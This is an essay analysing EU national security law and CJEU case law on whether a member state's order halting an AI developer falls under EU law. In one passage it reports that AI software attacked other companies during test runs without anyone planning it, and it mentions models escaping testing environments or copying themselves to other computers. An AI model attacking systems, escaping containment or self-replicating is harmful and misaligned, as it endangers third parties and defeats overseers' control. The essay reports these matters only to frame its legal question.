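# The EU national security clause in the Court of Justice, and whether it would cover a national order to halt an AI developer

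## The clause, the market rules and the order in question

The *Consolidated version of the Treaty on European Union* is one of two treaties in which the member states set out what the European Union is and what it may do. Its Article 4(2) ends with the sentence "In particular, national security remains the sole responsibility of each Member State." Governments and lawyers disagree about how far this sentence, the national security clause, reaches. On a narrow reading, it prevents the EU's institutions from taking over the job of intelligence services and armed forces. On a broad reading, anything a government does to protect national security lies outside EU law, and a company subject to such action cannot rely on EU law at all.

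The Court of Justice of the European Union, which has the last word on what EU law means, has rejected the broad reading. It has held several times that the mere fact that a measure protects national security does not make EU law inapplicable (the mere-fact rule). The Court has applied this rule to passport printing and phone records, but it has not had to apply it to a halting order, meaning a binding national order that requires a company to stop training or offering an AI model. Would the company have rights against such an order under EU law, or only under its own country's law?

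### The text and its origin

The clause is the last sentence of a longer paragraph. The sentence before it requires the Union to respect the states' essential functions, including protecting their territory, keeping law and order and safeguarding national security, and the words "in particular" tie the clause to that list. The next paragraph, Article 4(3), obliges the states to do whatever is needed to fulfil their duties under the Treaties and to refrain from anything that could jeopardise the Union's objectives. A government that cites Article 4 against EU law is therefore relying on an article that also requires it to comply with EU law. This doesn't settle the matter, but it makes the broad reading harder to support from the text alone.

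The clause came with the Treaty of Lisbon, which entered into force on 1 December 2009, according to the Official Journal of the European Union's *Consolidated versions of the Treaty on European Union* (2016). Where an article of the consolidated text took over an older provision, as Article 5 did, a note beside it gives the old number. Article 4 has no such note.

Under the principle of conferral in Article 5, the Union may act only within the powers that the states gave it in the Treaties, and every other power stays with the states. Article 4(1) repeats that the remaining powers stay with the states. The clause is therefore slightly puzzling, because if the states never gave the Union power over national security, they kept that power anyway. Either the clause is there for emphasis, or it has some further legal effect, as governments have argued.

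Member states must still follow EU law when they use a power that conferral leaves with them. Income tax, for instance, is largely a national matter, but a state may not tax workers from other member states more heavily than its own workers in the same situation. The dispute between the governments and the Court is more or less about whether security works the same way.

### The market rules

The first obstacle to a halting order would be the rules on trade between member states. Article 26 of the second treaty, the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union* (2020), or TFEU, defines the internal market as an area without internal frontiers in which goods, persons, services and capital move freely (the four freedoms). For companies, the relevant part of the free movement of persons is the right of establishment, which is the right to set up and run a business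 in another member state.

| Freedom | Rule | Where the security exception stands |
|---|---|---|
| Goods | Articles 34 and 35: no bans, quotas or similar limits on imports and exports between member states | Article 36 |
| Services | Article 56: no restrictions on serving a customer in another member state | Article 52, which Article 62 extends to services |
| Establishment | Article 49: no restrictions on nationals or companies of one member state doing business in another | Article 52 |
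| Capital | Article 63: no restrictions on movements of capital, including to and from countries outside the EU | Article 65 |

All of these exceptions include public security. Articles 36 and 65 also prohibit states from using their exceptions for arbitrary discrimination or as a disguised restriction. Article 52 of the TFEU is worded more narrowly, referring to special treatment for foreign nationals. For measures that treat everybody alike, the Court also accepts public-interest reasons that the Treaty does not list. Whatever the reason, the measure must be proportionate, meaning suitable for its aim, no more restrictive than necessary and not excessively burdensome for those affected.

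The security exceptions in Article 52 date from the 1957 treaty, according to the commentary chapter *Article 52 [Special Provision on Public Policy, Public Security, or Public Health]*, so states could plead security against the market rules for half a century before Lisbon. The Lisbon Treaty left those exceptions in place. They would have had much less use if every security measure already fell outside EU law. Their survival therefore counts against the broad reading, though not decisively, because public security is a wider idea than national security. A wave of armed robberies may threaten public security without threatening national security, a term the Court reserves for threats to the basic structures of the state and society. The article *National Security and New Forms of Surveillance* argues that the Court's descriptions of the two have grown so similar that they are hard to tell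 apart. A government that cannot show a national security threat can still plead public security to defend a halting order, but then nobody disputes that EU law applies.

The four freedoms are mostly prohibitions. To replace 27 national rulebooks with a common one, the EU passes harmonising legislation, usually under Article 114 of the TFEU, which lets the European Parliament and the Council (the ministers of the member states) bring national rules closer together for the sake of the internal market. The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, is one example. Once such legislation exists, states have less room for their own rules. A state that wants to keep a diverging rule must notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, which has six months to approve or reject it. A state that wants to introduce a new one needs new scientific evidence about the environment or the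 working environment, and a problem specific to its territory. A dangerous AI model fits these conditions poorly. Article 114(10) looks more useful to a worried government. It requires harmonising laws to include, in appropriate cases, a safeguard clause that lets states take provisional measures for reasons such as public security, under EU supervision.

### How a dispute reaches the Court

A company that objects to a national order sues in a national court. If the case depends on EU law, that court can ask the Court of Justice for a preliminary ruling (Broberg, *Preliminary References to the European Court of Justice*, 2014). The Court of Justice answers the question, and the national court then decides the case. The judgment in La Quadrature du Net, reproduced in Statewatch's *CJEU cases 511/18, 512/18 and 520/18* (2020), is a typical example. French and Belgian groups challenged national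 laws on the storage of phone and internet records, and France's highest administrative court and Belgium's Constitutional Court sent questions to the Court of Justice. The French questions arrived on 3 August 2018, and the Court answered on 6 October 2020.

Before the judges decide a case, one of the Court's 11 Advocates General usually publishes an Opinion that proposes a solution. Advocates General are members of the Court with the same protections as judges, but according to a European Parliament briefing they take no part in the decision. Eurofound, an EU agency, reports that the judges seem to follow their Opinions in most cases. An Opinion is therefore decent evidence of how the Court will rule, and it is often the first detailed reasoning available on a new point.

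### Scope and justification

Suppose a member state bans a doorbell camera made in another member state because its own intelligence service believes a hostile government can watch through the lens. The manufacturer sues.

The court first has to decide whether EU law applies to the ban at all, which is the scope question. If it does not, the manufacturer cannot rely on the free movement of goods and has to turn to the national constitution or the European Convention on Human Rights, a separate treaty with its own court in Strasbourg. If it does, the court moves to the justification question, which is whether the ban is allowed anyway because it serves an accepted aim and is proportionate. The government then has to show that the threat is real, that the ban would stop the spying, and that a milder step, such as a compulsory software update, would not be enough. The government may well win,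 perhaps easily, but it has to persuade a judge.

People often say that "national security is an exception to EU law" without distinguishing between two kinds of exception, both of which the TFEU contains. Article 51 excludes activities connected with the exercise of official authority from the freedom of establishment. Article 52 is a rule of justification and, as the commentary chapter on it stresses, exempts no activity. A state that relies on Article 52 therefore accepts that the freedom applies and argues that its interference is justified.

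Governments prefer to win on scope, because the case then ends before anyone examines their evidence. In La Quadrature du Net, nine governments cited the national security clause to argue that the EU's directive on privacy in electronic communications did not apply to data storage laws whose purpose was national security. The Court first decided that the directive did apply, then examined what it would permit.

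Two more recent cases, from Lithuania, show that the scope question can have more than one part. In 2022, after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, Lithuania brought in a law that let authorities exclude companies from public contracts on national security grounds. Autovici lost its chance at a contract for buying and renting cars, and Skinest Baltija at one for railway equipment. Both went to court, and the Supreme Court of Lithuania referred questions to the Court of Justice of the EU. The Court's *Avocat général Biondi : l'exclusion des marchés publics* (2026) summarises the Opinion that Advocate General Andrea Biondi delivered in September.

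In Biondi's view, the states alone assess their security needs, but the measures they take must respect EU law in areas that it governs. He found that the EU's legislation on public contracts does not apply to Lithuania's grounds for exclusion, because they are separate from the grounds in that legislation. But he said the general principles of EU law still apply, so the authority must consider the company's individual circumstances, give reasons, act proportionately and let the company challenge the decision before a judge. The Opinion does not bind the judges. A halting order would also be harder for a government to justify than an exclusion from a public contract, because ordering a company to stop its work is a much greater intrusion than refusing to buy from it.

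### The halting order

The question became a practical one in 2026. cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic, two American developers, had to admit that their software had attacked other companies during test runs without anybody planning it. The companies then paused training by their own decision. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, the Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and go into many products, began on 2 August, and the first formal requests for information went out on 29 August. By October the EU was investigating both companies, and Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the AI Act covers models that escape from a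 testing environment. A government that feared such a model and doubted that the EU could act in time might act alone, and national security would be the obvious reason to give.

No EU government seems to have ordered an AI developer to halt on national security grounds by December 2026, or to have publicly threatened to do so, though a secret order would leave little trace in the press. The nearest European event was a request about personal data. In November, UA.News' *Irish regulator halts X AI training on Grok Bot data* relayed a Politico report that Ireland's data protection regulator had asked the platform X to stop training AI models on data collected by its Grok Bot agent, and that X had complied. X could presumably have continued training on other data. A closer match comes from the United States. On 12 June Anthropic announced that it had suspended access to two of its most powerful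 models after the US Department of Commerce ordered it to on national security grounds. Xinhua's *EU official says Europe not security risk after U.S. AI access cut* (2026) noted that users in Europe also lost access. The Commission responded that measures against the risks of advanced AI should not discriminate against partners. EU law does not bind the United States, so the episode does not help answer the legal question, but it shows that a government might give such an order.

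The European case therefore has to be hypothetical. A member state, citing national security, orders a private company on its territory to stop a training run for 90 days. The company trains general-purpose AI models for civilian customers across the EU and has shareholders in other member states.

Several of these facts matter legally. Because the company is private, the order regulates somebody else's business, and the state cannot describe the training as its own activity. Because the customers are civilian, the state cannot say that it is merely managing its own defence supplies. Customers in other member states bring in the freedom to provide services: Article 56 protects a provider whose customer is in a different member state, and its text does not exempt restrictions that come from the provider's own government. Foreign shareholders bring in establishment, if they hold enough to run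 the company, and otherwise capital. (The company also has to be a commercial one, because Article 54 leaves non-profit bodies out of the right of establishment, and some AI developers have had non-profit parents.)

Two details make the case harder. First, the order stops training but does not affect models already on sale, so the state can argue that it has only delayed a cross-border service, not yet restricted one. Second, the order lasts 90 days, while the Court took 26 months to answer the French questions in La Quadrature du Net. The company would surely ask for the Court's faster procedure for urgent cases, but the order could still easily expire before a ruling. The company would then be suing mainly for damages or to prevent a second order.

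## Passport printing in Austria and a quarry in Hungary: security claims tested under market rules

### A man refused entry to Britain

The mere-fact rule took its present form in the Court of Justice of the European Union's judgment in *ZZ v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2013). According to the judgment, ZZ had French and Algerian nationality. He married a British national in 1990, had eight children with her, and lived lawfully in Britain until 2005. In August of that year, after he had left for Algeria, the Home Secretary cancelled his right of residence. When he travelled back in September 2006, the Home Secretary refused him entry on grounds of public security and removed him to Algeria.

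ZZ appealed to the Special Immigration Appeals Commission (SIAC), a British court that can hear evidence in secret. The government showed its full case only to the judges and two special advocates. These lawyers act for an appellant in closed sessions, but after seeing the secret material they may not discuss the case with him unless SIAC allows it. SIAC dismissed the appeal, finding that ZZ had taken part in the activities of the Armed Islamic Group, an Algerian armed organisation, in 1995 and 1996. It admitted in its public judgment that he had learnt "little of the case against" him, and explained why it disbelieved his denials only in a second judgment that he could not read.

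The Court of Appeal in London then asked the Court of Justice whether ZZ had a right to know at least the essence of the grounds against him. Italy said that the Court should not answer. Citing Article 4(2), it argued that state security is a matter for the states alone, so the question fell outside the EU's competence.

The Court rejected this in paragraph 38. It said that the question concerned the meaning of an EU directive on the free movement of citizens, and that the dispute was real. It added that although the states take the measures needed for their own security, "the mere fact that a decision concerns State security" cannot make EU law inapplicable.

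Italy had cited Article 4(2) by number, but the Court did not mention it in paragraph 38. The only authority the Court gave was paragraph 45 of Commission v Italy, a 2009 judgment about customs duties on imported military equipment, decided under the pre-Lisbon treaties. In that line of cases, the Court inferred from the treaty's structure that it contained no general exception for security measures. Seven articles let a state depart from the common rules where public safety is at stake, and each deals with exceptional and clearly defined cases. The Court had reasoned in much the same way as early as 1986, in Johnston, a case about a policewoman in Northern Ireland.

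So the rule is older than the national security clause, and in ZZ the Court applied it without considering whether the clause had changed anything. A government could fairly object to this, but those exceptions survived Lisbon, so the inference is as sound now as it was in 2009.

ZZ was also an easy case. The Home Secretary acted under British rules that implemented the directive, which allows states to refuse entry on grounds of public security and sets conditions for doing so. A state that uses a power regulated by a directive can hardly claim that the directive does not apply. A halting order might rest on national law alone, and a government could then argue that ZZ does not cover it. But the wording of paragraph 38 is broader than the facts, and the Court has since repeated the rule in harder cases, including Privacy International and La Quadrature du Net. The word "mere" means that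 a security purpose alone is not enough to take a measure outside EU law, but it leaves open whether a security purpose combined with something else could be.

### What the state had to disclose

The directive requires a state to inform people "precisely and in full" of the grounds for refusing them entry, unless this would be contrary to the interests of state security. The Court read this exception narrowly in light of Article 47 of the Charter, which guarantees an effective remedy before a court.

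An authority that wants to withhold its grounds or evidence must prove that disclosure would in fact compromise state security. The court may not accept the authority's reasons without checking them (paragraph 61). The national judge must have access to all the grounds and evidence and examine them independently. If the judge concludes that security does not prevent disclosure, the authority can either disclose the missing material or defend its decision on the basis of what it has already disclosed.

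If the judge agrees that disclosure would do harm, the state may withhold evidence, because disclosing it can put an informant's life at risk or reveal how an intelligence service works. Under paragraph 65, however, the state may not withhold the essence of the grounds. The judge must also consider whether evidence deserves less weight because the person never saw it.

The case then returned to the Court of Appeal in London, which held in January 2014 that the need to protect confidential evidence could not justify hiding the essence of the grounds (WLR Daily, *ZZ (France) v Secretary of State for the Home Department (No 2)*, 2014). Lord Justice Richards called disclosure of that essence a minimum requirement that "cannot yield to the demands of national security".

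Sometimes a government cannot disclose even the essence of its case without revealing the secret. If the whole case against a man is that he attended a meeting of four people, telling him so may expose the informant among the other three. The Court did not exempt such cases. It left national law to determine what happens if the state still withholds the essence, and the state would probably lose.

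A company would probably get the same protection. ZZ relied on a directive about people, but the Court took the minimum from Article 47 of the Charter, which companies can also invoke once EU law applies. The Opinion on the two Lithuanian companies shut out of public contracts supports this. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Advocate General Biondi* (2026), an excluded company must learn at least the substance of the decision, though not classified information, and the reviewing court must have access to the full file, including the confidential parts. Biondi also wants the evidence to be recent enough to reflect the current threat. Under a halting order, a government would probably have to tell the developer what it fears (for example, that the model in training can break into other companies' systems) but need not reveal how it found out.

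### Who prints Austria's passports

ZZ established that EU law applies to security decisions and that a judge must be able to check them. Commission v Austria, decided on 20 March 2018, concerned the next step, a state's attempt to show that it needed to break the ordinary rules.

Austria gave the printing of its official documents to one company, Österreichische Staatsdruckerei (OeSD, "Austrian state printing office"), without inviting other bids. A speaker in the Austrian Parliament later listed the documents that the ruling covered: passports with chips, emergency passports, residence permits, identity cards, driving licences in card format and vehicle registration certificates with chips. OeSD had once belonged to the state, but by 2015 it was a private company listed on the Vienna Stock Exchange, according to Agence Europe's *Austria referred to Court for procurement breaches* (2015).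 Ministries could not have used another printer, because the law on the state printing office reserved the production of passports and similar secure documents for OeSD, as the Austrian MP Harald Stefan (2019) pointed out.

EU legislation requires public bodies to put contracts above a certain value out to tender across the Union. In December 2015 the Commission announced that it would bring an infringement action against Austria in the Court of Justice. In such an action the Commission sues a member state directly, so the case did not depend on a lawsuit by a disappointed printer or on questions from a national court. The Commission could bring the same kind of action against a government that ordered an AI developer to halt, even if the developer chose not to sue.

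Austria argued that its printing contracts fell under existing exceptions. The directives on public contracts exempted contracts that a state had declared secret, that needed special security measures, or that concerned the state's essential interests. Article 346 of the TFEU adds that no state has to supply information if it considers disclosure contrary to the essential interests of its security. Austria wanted the work done in one place and supervised by its own authorities, with a reliable supply and a company it could trust with confidential data.

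These aims were reasonable, and the Court did not say otherwise. It asked whether Austria could have achieved them with a tender. Sanchez-Graells's *Why call it essential national interest when you mean control* quotes the two passages that decided the case. A state that relies on the exceptions must show that it needs them to protect its essential security interests (paragraph 78) and that a competitive tender could not have protected those interests (paragraph 79).

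Austria could not show this for any of its concerns. If it wanted a single printer for all the documents, it could run a tender to choose one (paragraphs 81 to 83). If it wanted to supervise the work, it could write inspection rights into the contract (paragraphs 84 to 86). A contract could also guarantee supply. Confidentiality was probably Austria's best point, but the Court said in paragraph 90 that "a duty of secrecy" could protect the data within the tender rules. Austria could also check whether a bidder was trustworthy before giving it the work. On all these points, the Court followed the strict approach that Advocate General Kokott (2017) had proposed eight months earlier in *Commission v Austria*.

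Sanchez-Graells thinks the decisive point was how easily Austria could have recreated its arrangements with a different printer. He notes that a state can legitimately avoid the tender rules if it controls the company much as it controls its own departments, because it is then doing the work itself. Austria had sold the printing office but wanted to keep treating it as part of the state. A government that halts a private AI developer would face the same difficulty. It can keep dangerous work in its own laboratories, but once it has left that work to private companies, market rules apply.

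Austria held its tender, and OeSD won it. OeSD's *Moving into a secure future* (2019) announced that passports, driving licences and the other documents would still come from the company's high-security site in Vienna. Austria therefore kept the supplier it trusted and ended its breach of EU law, which suggests that its security never depended on skipping the tender.

### Why the state has to prove its case

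Both judgments require the state to prove that it needs an exception. In ZZ the Court took this rule from Commission v Finland, another of the 2009 cases on military equipment, so states have borne the same burden in cases about arms imports, a suspected terrorist and the printing of driving licences.

Ordinary legal method explains part of this. A security exception departs from the tender and free movement rules, and whoever claims an exception normally has to show that its conditions are met. The Court also reads exceptions strictly, though in ZZ it added that a strict reading must not deprive the exception of its effect. If a government's word were enough, each state would decide for itself how far the common rules bound it, and a government that favoured a particular supplier would have a reason to claim a security interest.

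There is also a practical reason for the state to bear the burden of proof. Only the state knows what its intelligence services have found. A printer in another member state cannot prove that no threat exists, so the state would win every case if the printer bore the burden.

The obvious objection is that judges are poor at assessing threats, and that wrongly striking down a ban, which may lead to deaths, is worse than wrongly upholding one, which loses a company money. The Court partly meets this objection by leaving each state to define its essential security interests and mostly asking only whether the measure was necessary to protect them. Judging necessity was manageable in the printing case because anyone can understand a confidentiality clause. A judge would have much less to go on with an AI model whose dangers experts dispute, and I expect the outcome would depend heavily on who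 bears the burden of proof.

A government that halted a training run would also have to show that a milder measure would not have worked. Austria lost because it failed to show this. The government would need evidence, for example, that putting inspectors in the data centre or barring the developer from connecting the unfinished model to the internet would have been too slow or too weak.

### A quarry in Hungary

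In Xella Magyarország, decided on 13 July 2023, the Hungarian government intervened in a deal between private companies. That is closer to a halting order than Austria's choice of its own supplier.

Xella, a Hungarian company, wanted to buy Janes és Társa, another Hungarian company, which ran a gravel, sand and clay quarry. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union (2023), Xella was owned by a German company, which was owned by a Luxembourg company, which belonged indirectly to a Bermuda parent ultimately owned by an Irish national. Hungarian law let the government screen foreign purchases of "strategic" companies. The minister classed the quarry as strategic and blocked the sale, arguing that indirect ownership by a company from Bermuda would make the supply of raw materials to the building trade less secure in the longer term, especially in the surrounding region.

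The quarry produced less than 1% of Hungary's aggregates, according to Mondaq's *Impact of the first CJEU FDI Regulation judgment*, and Xella was already buying about 90% of its output. Unlike the Court, the Mondaq article describes Xella as the target of the purchase.

Xella went to court in Budapest. CEE Legal Matters' *Nothing is cast in concrete except for the free movement of capital* reports that the judges referred a question about the free movement of capital and asked the Court of Justice to take Article 4(2) into account. The Court held that the EU regulation on screening foreign direct investment did not govern the deal, because the buyer was an EU company and was not a front for getting round the rules. It turned instead to the freedom of establishment, since Xella was buying the whole company. Xella's owners in Germany and Luxembourg connected the case to other member states,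 and its parent in Bermuda did not deprive it of its rights. An American AI developer's EU subsidiary could use this reasoning. If it is formed and based in a member state, it keeps its freedom of establishment even if its profits end up in California.

Hungary therefore had to justify the veto. According to Kluwer Competition Law Blog's *Check out my gravel pit* (2023), it had to show a genuine and sufficiently serious threat to a fundamental interest of society. The Court developed this test in cases about expelling individuals, starting with Bouchereau in 1977, and here applied it to a company buying a quarry. SIAC had used almost the same words about ZZ.

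Hungary had trouble with both parts of the formula. It had to identify an interest that society as a whole cannot do without. CEE Legal Matters' *ECJ gives its judgment in the Xella case* points to paragraph 68, where the Court repeated that securing supplies of petroleum, telecommunications and energy in a crisis may count as public security. The Court refused to put gravel, sand and clay for local builders in the same class. Hungary also had to show a real and serious threat to that interest, and it is hard to see how a change of owner at such a small quarry could have left the country short of gravel. Gravel is heavy and cheap, so few owners, in Bermuda or elsewhere, would find it worth exporting.

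The Advocate General was more favourable to Hungary. According to IEU Monitoring's summary, she accepted that securing certain raw materials in a crisis could justify a restriction, and would have let the Hungarian court decide whether the minister had adequately explained the threat. The judges instead settled the point themselves. Their ruling shows that the Court will sometimes decide that an interest is not important enough to justify a restriction, even if the government sincerely believes it is.

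Xella is weaker evidence about national security because Hungary was defending its supply of building materials, and few people would call a disruption to that supply a threat to the basic structures of the state. The case shows how strictly the Court applies the public security test to companies, but a government facing a real national security threat would be in a much stronger position.

### Petrol in Ireland

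The state won in Campus Oil (1984), which also concerned security of supply. Ireland had a single oil refinery, at Whitegate in County Cork, and the government worried about losing it. The Fuels (Control of Supplies) Order 1982 required companies that imported petroleum products to buy a share of what they needed from Whitegate, at a price set by the minister. The share was up to 35%, according to the questions that the Irish court sent to the Court of Justice. Six Irish oil traders sued.

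The Court found that the purchase duty restricted trade between member states, because the fuel traders had to buy from Whitegate replaced fuel they could have imported, but it held that public security could justify the restriction. *Campus Oil Limited*, a German case note, explains that the Court considered a minimum supply of petroleum at all times vital to the state's existence, and did not rest its decision on economic considerations. Without fuel, ambulances, power stations and the government would stop working.

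The European Economic Community already had rules on oil stocks and on sharing oil in a shortage. Opponents said these rules made the Irish scheme unnecessary. The Court replied that the rules reduced the risk but did not unconditionally assure Ireland of the minimum it needed. A government that halts an AI developer would probably argue the same about the AI Act, that its common rules help but do not guarantee that anyone will act in time.

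The Court also held that Ireland could impose the duty only if the refinery could not sell its products at competitive prices on the open market, and only for the quantities needed to cover minimum supply in a crisis and keep the refinery running. These limits mattered when Greece tried a similar scheme. An Irish minister assured Ireland's parliament, the Oireachtas (1990), that the Commission's case against Greece was no threat to Whitegate, because Ireland had only one refinery and the situation in Greece was completely different. The Court ruled against Greece in December 1990, having found no proof that the Greek refineries needed the scheme to survive.

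Huhta, in *The Evolution of the Public Security Defence in EU Free Movement Law*, takes Campus Oil as the starting point for the modern case law on energy security. Ireland in that case and Hungary in Xella were both preparing for a shortage that might never come, and Ireland was not running out of oil in 1982. But Ireland could show that a shortage would cripple the state and that a closed refinery could not quickly reopen. Hungary could show neither about one small quarry. The Irish measure was also milder, since importers could still buy most of their oil wherever they liked, while the Hungarian minister stopped the sale altogether.

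The interest behind a halting order could easily be serious enough, since an AI system that might shut down a power grid or a telephone network threatens two of the services that the Court listed in Xella. As with the Irish refinery, a government could also argue that it has to act before the crisis, because a model that has copied itself to other computers may be impossible to recall. But the order would stop the developer's work completely, as the Hungarian veto stopped the sale, and the government would have to show that this particular model posed the threat. If it could show only that AI in general is dangerous, it would be in much the same position as the Hungarian minister, who had a plausible worry about supply but had not shown that the sale of this quarry threatened it.

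## Privacy International: when a state acts through a private company

Whereas Hungary and Ireland were protecting supplies of gravel and petrol, the British government in Privacy International (case C-623/17) was protecting the work of its intelligence services, which few people would deny is a matter of national security. But it had made private companies supply those services with data, and whether EU law applied depended on that.

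### Bulk data under a 1984 statute

Section 94 of the Telecommunications Act 1984 let a minister give directions to a telecoms company in the interests of national security or of relations with another country. A direction could require the company to do something or refrain from it, so in principle a minister could have used the section for something like a halting order. According to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal's *Privacy International v Secretary of State for Foreign and Commonwealth Affairs* (2017), ministers used it to make companies hand over communications data in bulk to MI5, the domestic security service, and GCHQ, which intercepts communications. The data included who contacted whom, when and from where, but not what anybody said. The government did not publicly admit the practice until November 2015.

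Privacy International, a campaign group based in London, sued two ministers and the intelligence agencies before the tribunal, a British court that hears complaints about those agencies. In October 2016 the tribunal held that the scheme had breached the right to privacy in the European Convention on Human Rights while it was secret. It found that the scheme had complied once it became public, apart from two points it left open. The tribunal had not yet dealt with EU law.

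Two months later, in Tele2 Sverige and Watson, the Court of Justice ruled on Swedish and British laws that required telecoms companies to store customer data for the authorities. The tribunal identified four conditions in the judgment for access to such data. As a rule, the authorities may look only at the data of people they suspect of involvement in serious crime. A court or independent body must approve access beforehand, except in an emergency. The authorities must tell the people affected once doing so can no longer harm the investigation. The data must stay in the EU.

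The government told the tribunal that these conditions would "effectively cripple" its bulk work. The agencies search everybody's records for people nobody yet suspects, whereas a detective usually has a suspect. After the attacks in London and Glasgow in 2007, for example, MI5 used bulk data to establish within hours that the same people were responsible for both. An independent review led by the lawyer David Anderson found that targeted searches could not have made this connection nearly as fast. The tribunal accepted the evidence and found that bulk data was essential to the country's national security.

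In September 2017 the Investigatory Powers Tribunal decided to ask the Court of Justice for a preliminary ruling on whether a direction to hand over bulk data falls within EU law, given Article 4 of the Treaty on European Union. If it does, the second question was whether the Watson conditions apply, or any others that go beyond the European Convention on Human Rights.

The tribunal asked the Court nothing about another collection, the agencies' "bulk personal data", because the government confirmed that the agencies did not compel anybody to supply it. They had done so once, but their rules no longer allowed it. So the Court only had to consider companies acting under orders. A company that hands over data voluntarily would raise different questions, though EU data protection law would probably still bind the company.

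### The argument from Article 4(2)

The government argued that the principle of conferral left national security with the states. The Charter binds states only when they implement EU law, and it cannot extend the Union's powers. The government concluded that the Union had no jurisdiction over the collection of data for national security, and that a court should therefore not treat national security as an exception to be read strictly.

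In February 2016, EU leaders offered Britain a settlement before its referendum on membership. It stated that the national security clause "does not constitute a derogation from Union law" and should not be read restrictively. The settlement never took effect, but the British government argued that the statement could still be used to interpret the Treaty.

Privacy International replied that national security was not a "magic lamp". In its view, "sole responsibility" meant sole executive responsibility, so that the state alone decides how much money GCHQ gets, whom it hires and where it has its headquarters. The tribunal found this unpersuasive and called the examples "trifling", fairly, since the states hardly needed a treaty clause to keep control of such matters. Privacy International had a stronger argument when it cited ZZ and the mere-fact rule.

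### The 2006 ruling on airline passengers

The government's best precedent was a Court of Justice judgment, Parliament v Council and Commission (C-317/04 and C-318/04). After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States required airlines to give its customs service access to their booking records. The EU's 1995 data protection directive allowed companies to send personal data abroad only if the receiving country protected it adequately. In 2004 the European Commission decided that the American customs service met this standard. The European Parliament disagreed and sued.

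The Parliament won in May 2006, but on a ground that did not help passengers. The Court annulled the Commission's decision because the directive excluded processing that concerned public security, defence or state security, and so did not cover these transfers. Airlines had collected the data to sell tickets, the Court said in paragraph 57, but transferring it to American customs was a different kind of processing, which the authorities considered necessary for public security. It added in paragraph 58 that this was so even though private companies had collected the data for commercial purposes and arranged the transfer themselves. The transfer fell within "a framework established by the public authorities that relates to public security".

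The British case was much the same, with phone companies in place of the airlines and GCHQ in place of American customs. The Investigatory Powers Tribunal also saw the similarity. It read the 2006 ruling as a test of purpose, under which processing data to further an essential function of the state lies outside EU law, whoever does it. It also pointed out that in Watson the Court had mentioned neither this ruling nor Article 4(2).

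### Whose activity is it?

The Court answered on 6 October 2020 as a Grand Chamber, its 15-judge formation for important cases, and delivered La Quadrature du Net the same day. According to its press release on the two judgments, the EU's 2002 directive on privacy in electronic communications (the ePrivacy Directive) applies to national laws that require providers to store data or pass it to the authorities (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2020). Knight (2020), a barrister, writes that the Court rejected the tribunal's view that such transfers fell outside EU law altogether.

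The reasoning starts from two provisions of the ePrivacy Directive that are hard to reconcile. Article 1(3) excludes activities concerning public security, defence and state security from the directive. Article 15(1) lets states restrict the confidentiality of communications to protect national security if the restriction is necessary, proportionate and in line with the general principles of EU law. If Article 1(3) excluded every security measure, Article 15(1) would set conditions for laws that the directive did not govern.

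The Court resolved this by asking whose activity a national law regulates. A phone company that stores its customers' records or sends them to an intelligence agency is processing personal data as the provider of a service that the directive governs. A law that requires this therefore regulates the company's activity, and the directive applies to the law even if its purpose is national security. Article 1(3) excludes only activities that the state carries out itself.

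In paragraph 103 of La Quadrature du Net, the Court said that the ePrivacy Directive does not apply when a state itself interferes with the confidentiality of communications, without requiring providers to process data. The people affected must rely on national law, including the constitution, and on the European Convention on Human Rights. A separate EU directive covers the police. In paragraph 104 the Court concluded that the French and Belgian laws fell within the ePrivacy Directive because they made providers store data. It reached the same conclusion about the British directions.

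Suppose an intelligence service wants to know which phones were near an embassy on a particular night. It can park a van with its own receiver outside, or it can order the phone company to send a list. Both methods provide much the same information for the same purpose, but only the order falls within the directive. This looks arbitrary from the point of view of the phone users, which is the main complaint of Maria Tzanou and Plixavra Vogiatzoglou in *National Security and New Forms of Surveillance*. They would ask whether a measure affects an individual's data, no matter who handles it. The distinction makes more sense from the phone company's point of view, because only the order affects how it must run part of its business.

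### How the Court set the 2006 ruling aside

The Court did not overrule its judgment on airline passengers, but in paragraph 101 of La Quadrature du Net it held that the judgment could not be carried over to the ePrivacy Directive, which is worded differently from the 1995 directive. The 1995 directive excluded security processing in general terms, whoever carried it out, while the ePrivacy Directive covers all processing by providers, including processing that the authorities order. The Court conceded that the same processing might fall within the older exclusion.

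In paragraph 102 the Court added that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) had replaced the 1995 directive in 2018. The GDPR does not apply when the competent authorities process data to fight crime or protect public security. The Court inferred that private parties who process data for those purposes are still bound by it, so the Court's reading of the ePrivacy Directive matched the GDPR.

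The wording of the two directives differs less than paragraph 101 suggests. The 1995 directive excluded "processing operations" concerning public security, defence and state security, and the ePrivacy Directive excludes "activities" concerning the same things. Neither phrase specifies who must be acting. The Court relied more on Article 15(1) of the ePrivacy Directive, but Article 13(1) of the 1995 directive similarly let states restrict its rules to protect national security. The Court did not use Article 13(1) in 2006 to bring the airlines inside the directive, although it could have.

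Vogiatzoglou, who drafted this part of *National Security and New Forms of Surveillance* according to its accepted version, finds another inconsistency. In Watson the Court accepted that laws passed under Article 15(1) concern activities characteristic of states, but still applied the directive to them. In Ministerio Fiscal, a Spanish case from 2018, and again in 2020, it said that such laws cannot be regarded as activities characteristic of states. Vogiatzoglou welcomes the result but calls the reasoning "far from robust". The Court would probably have been clearer if it had said that it no longer agreed with its 2006 judgment.

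### Why the British scheme failed

Having found that the directive applied, the Court considered whether the scheme was justified. It accepted that national security can justify more serious intrusions than fighting crime can. But British ministers could order companies to transmit everybody's traffic and location data, including that of people without even an indirect link to any threat. Because the data went straight to the agencies, transmission already amounted to general access. The Court held that this went beyond what was strictly necessary. The case note *Privacy Int'l v. Secretary of State for Foreign & Commonwealth Affairs* (2021) describes the ruling as a bar on laws that enable bulk transmission.

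The Court did not dispute the specialist tribunal's finding that bulk data was essential, and the aim was as serious as any a state can have. Britain still lost because the scheme was too broad. An order halting an AI developer would be easier to defend on that point, because it would name one company, and possibly one training run, instead of affecting an entire population. But it would burden the company more, since the phone companies could carry on with their business while the developer would have to stop.

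Britain left the EU in January 2020, but EU law continued to apply there until the end of that year. In July 2021 the tribunal declared that section 94, which Parliament had by then repealed, had been incompatible with EU law.

### Does the distinction cover every company?

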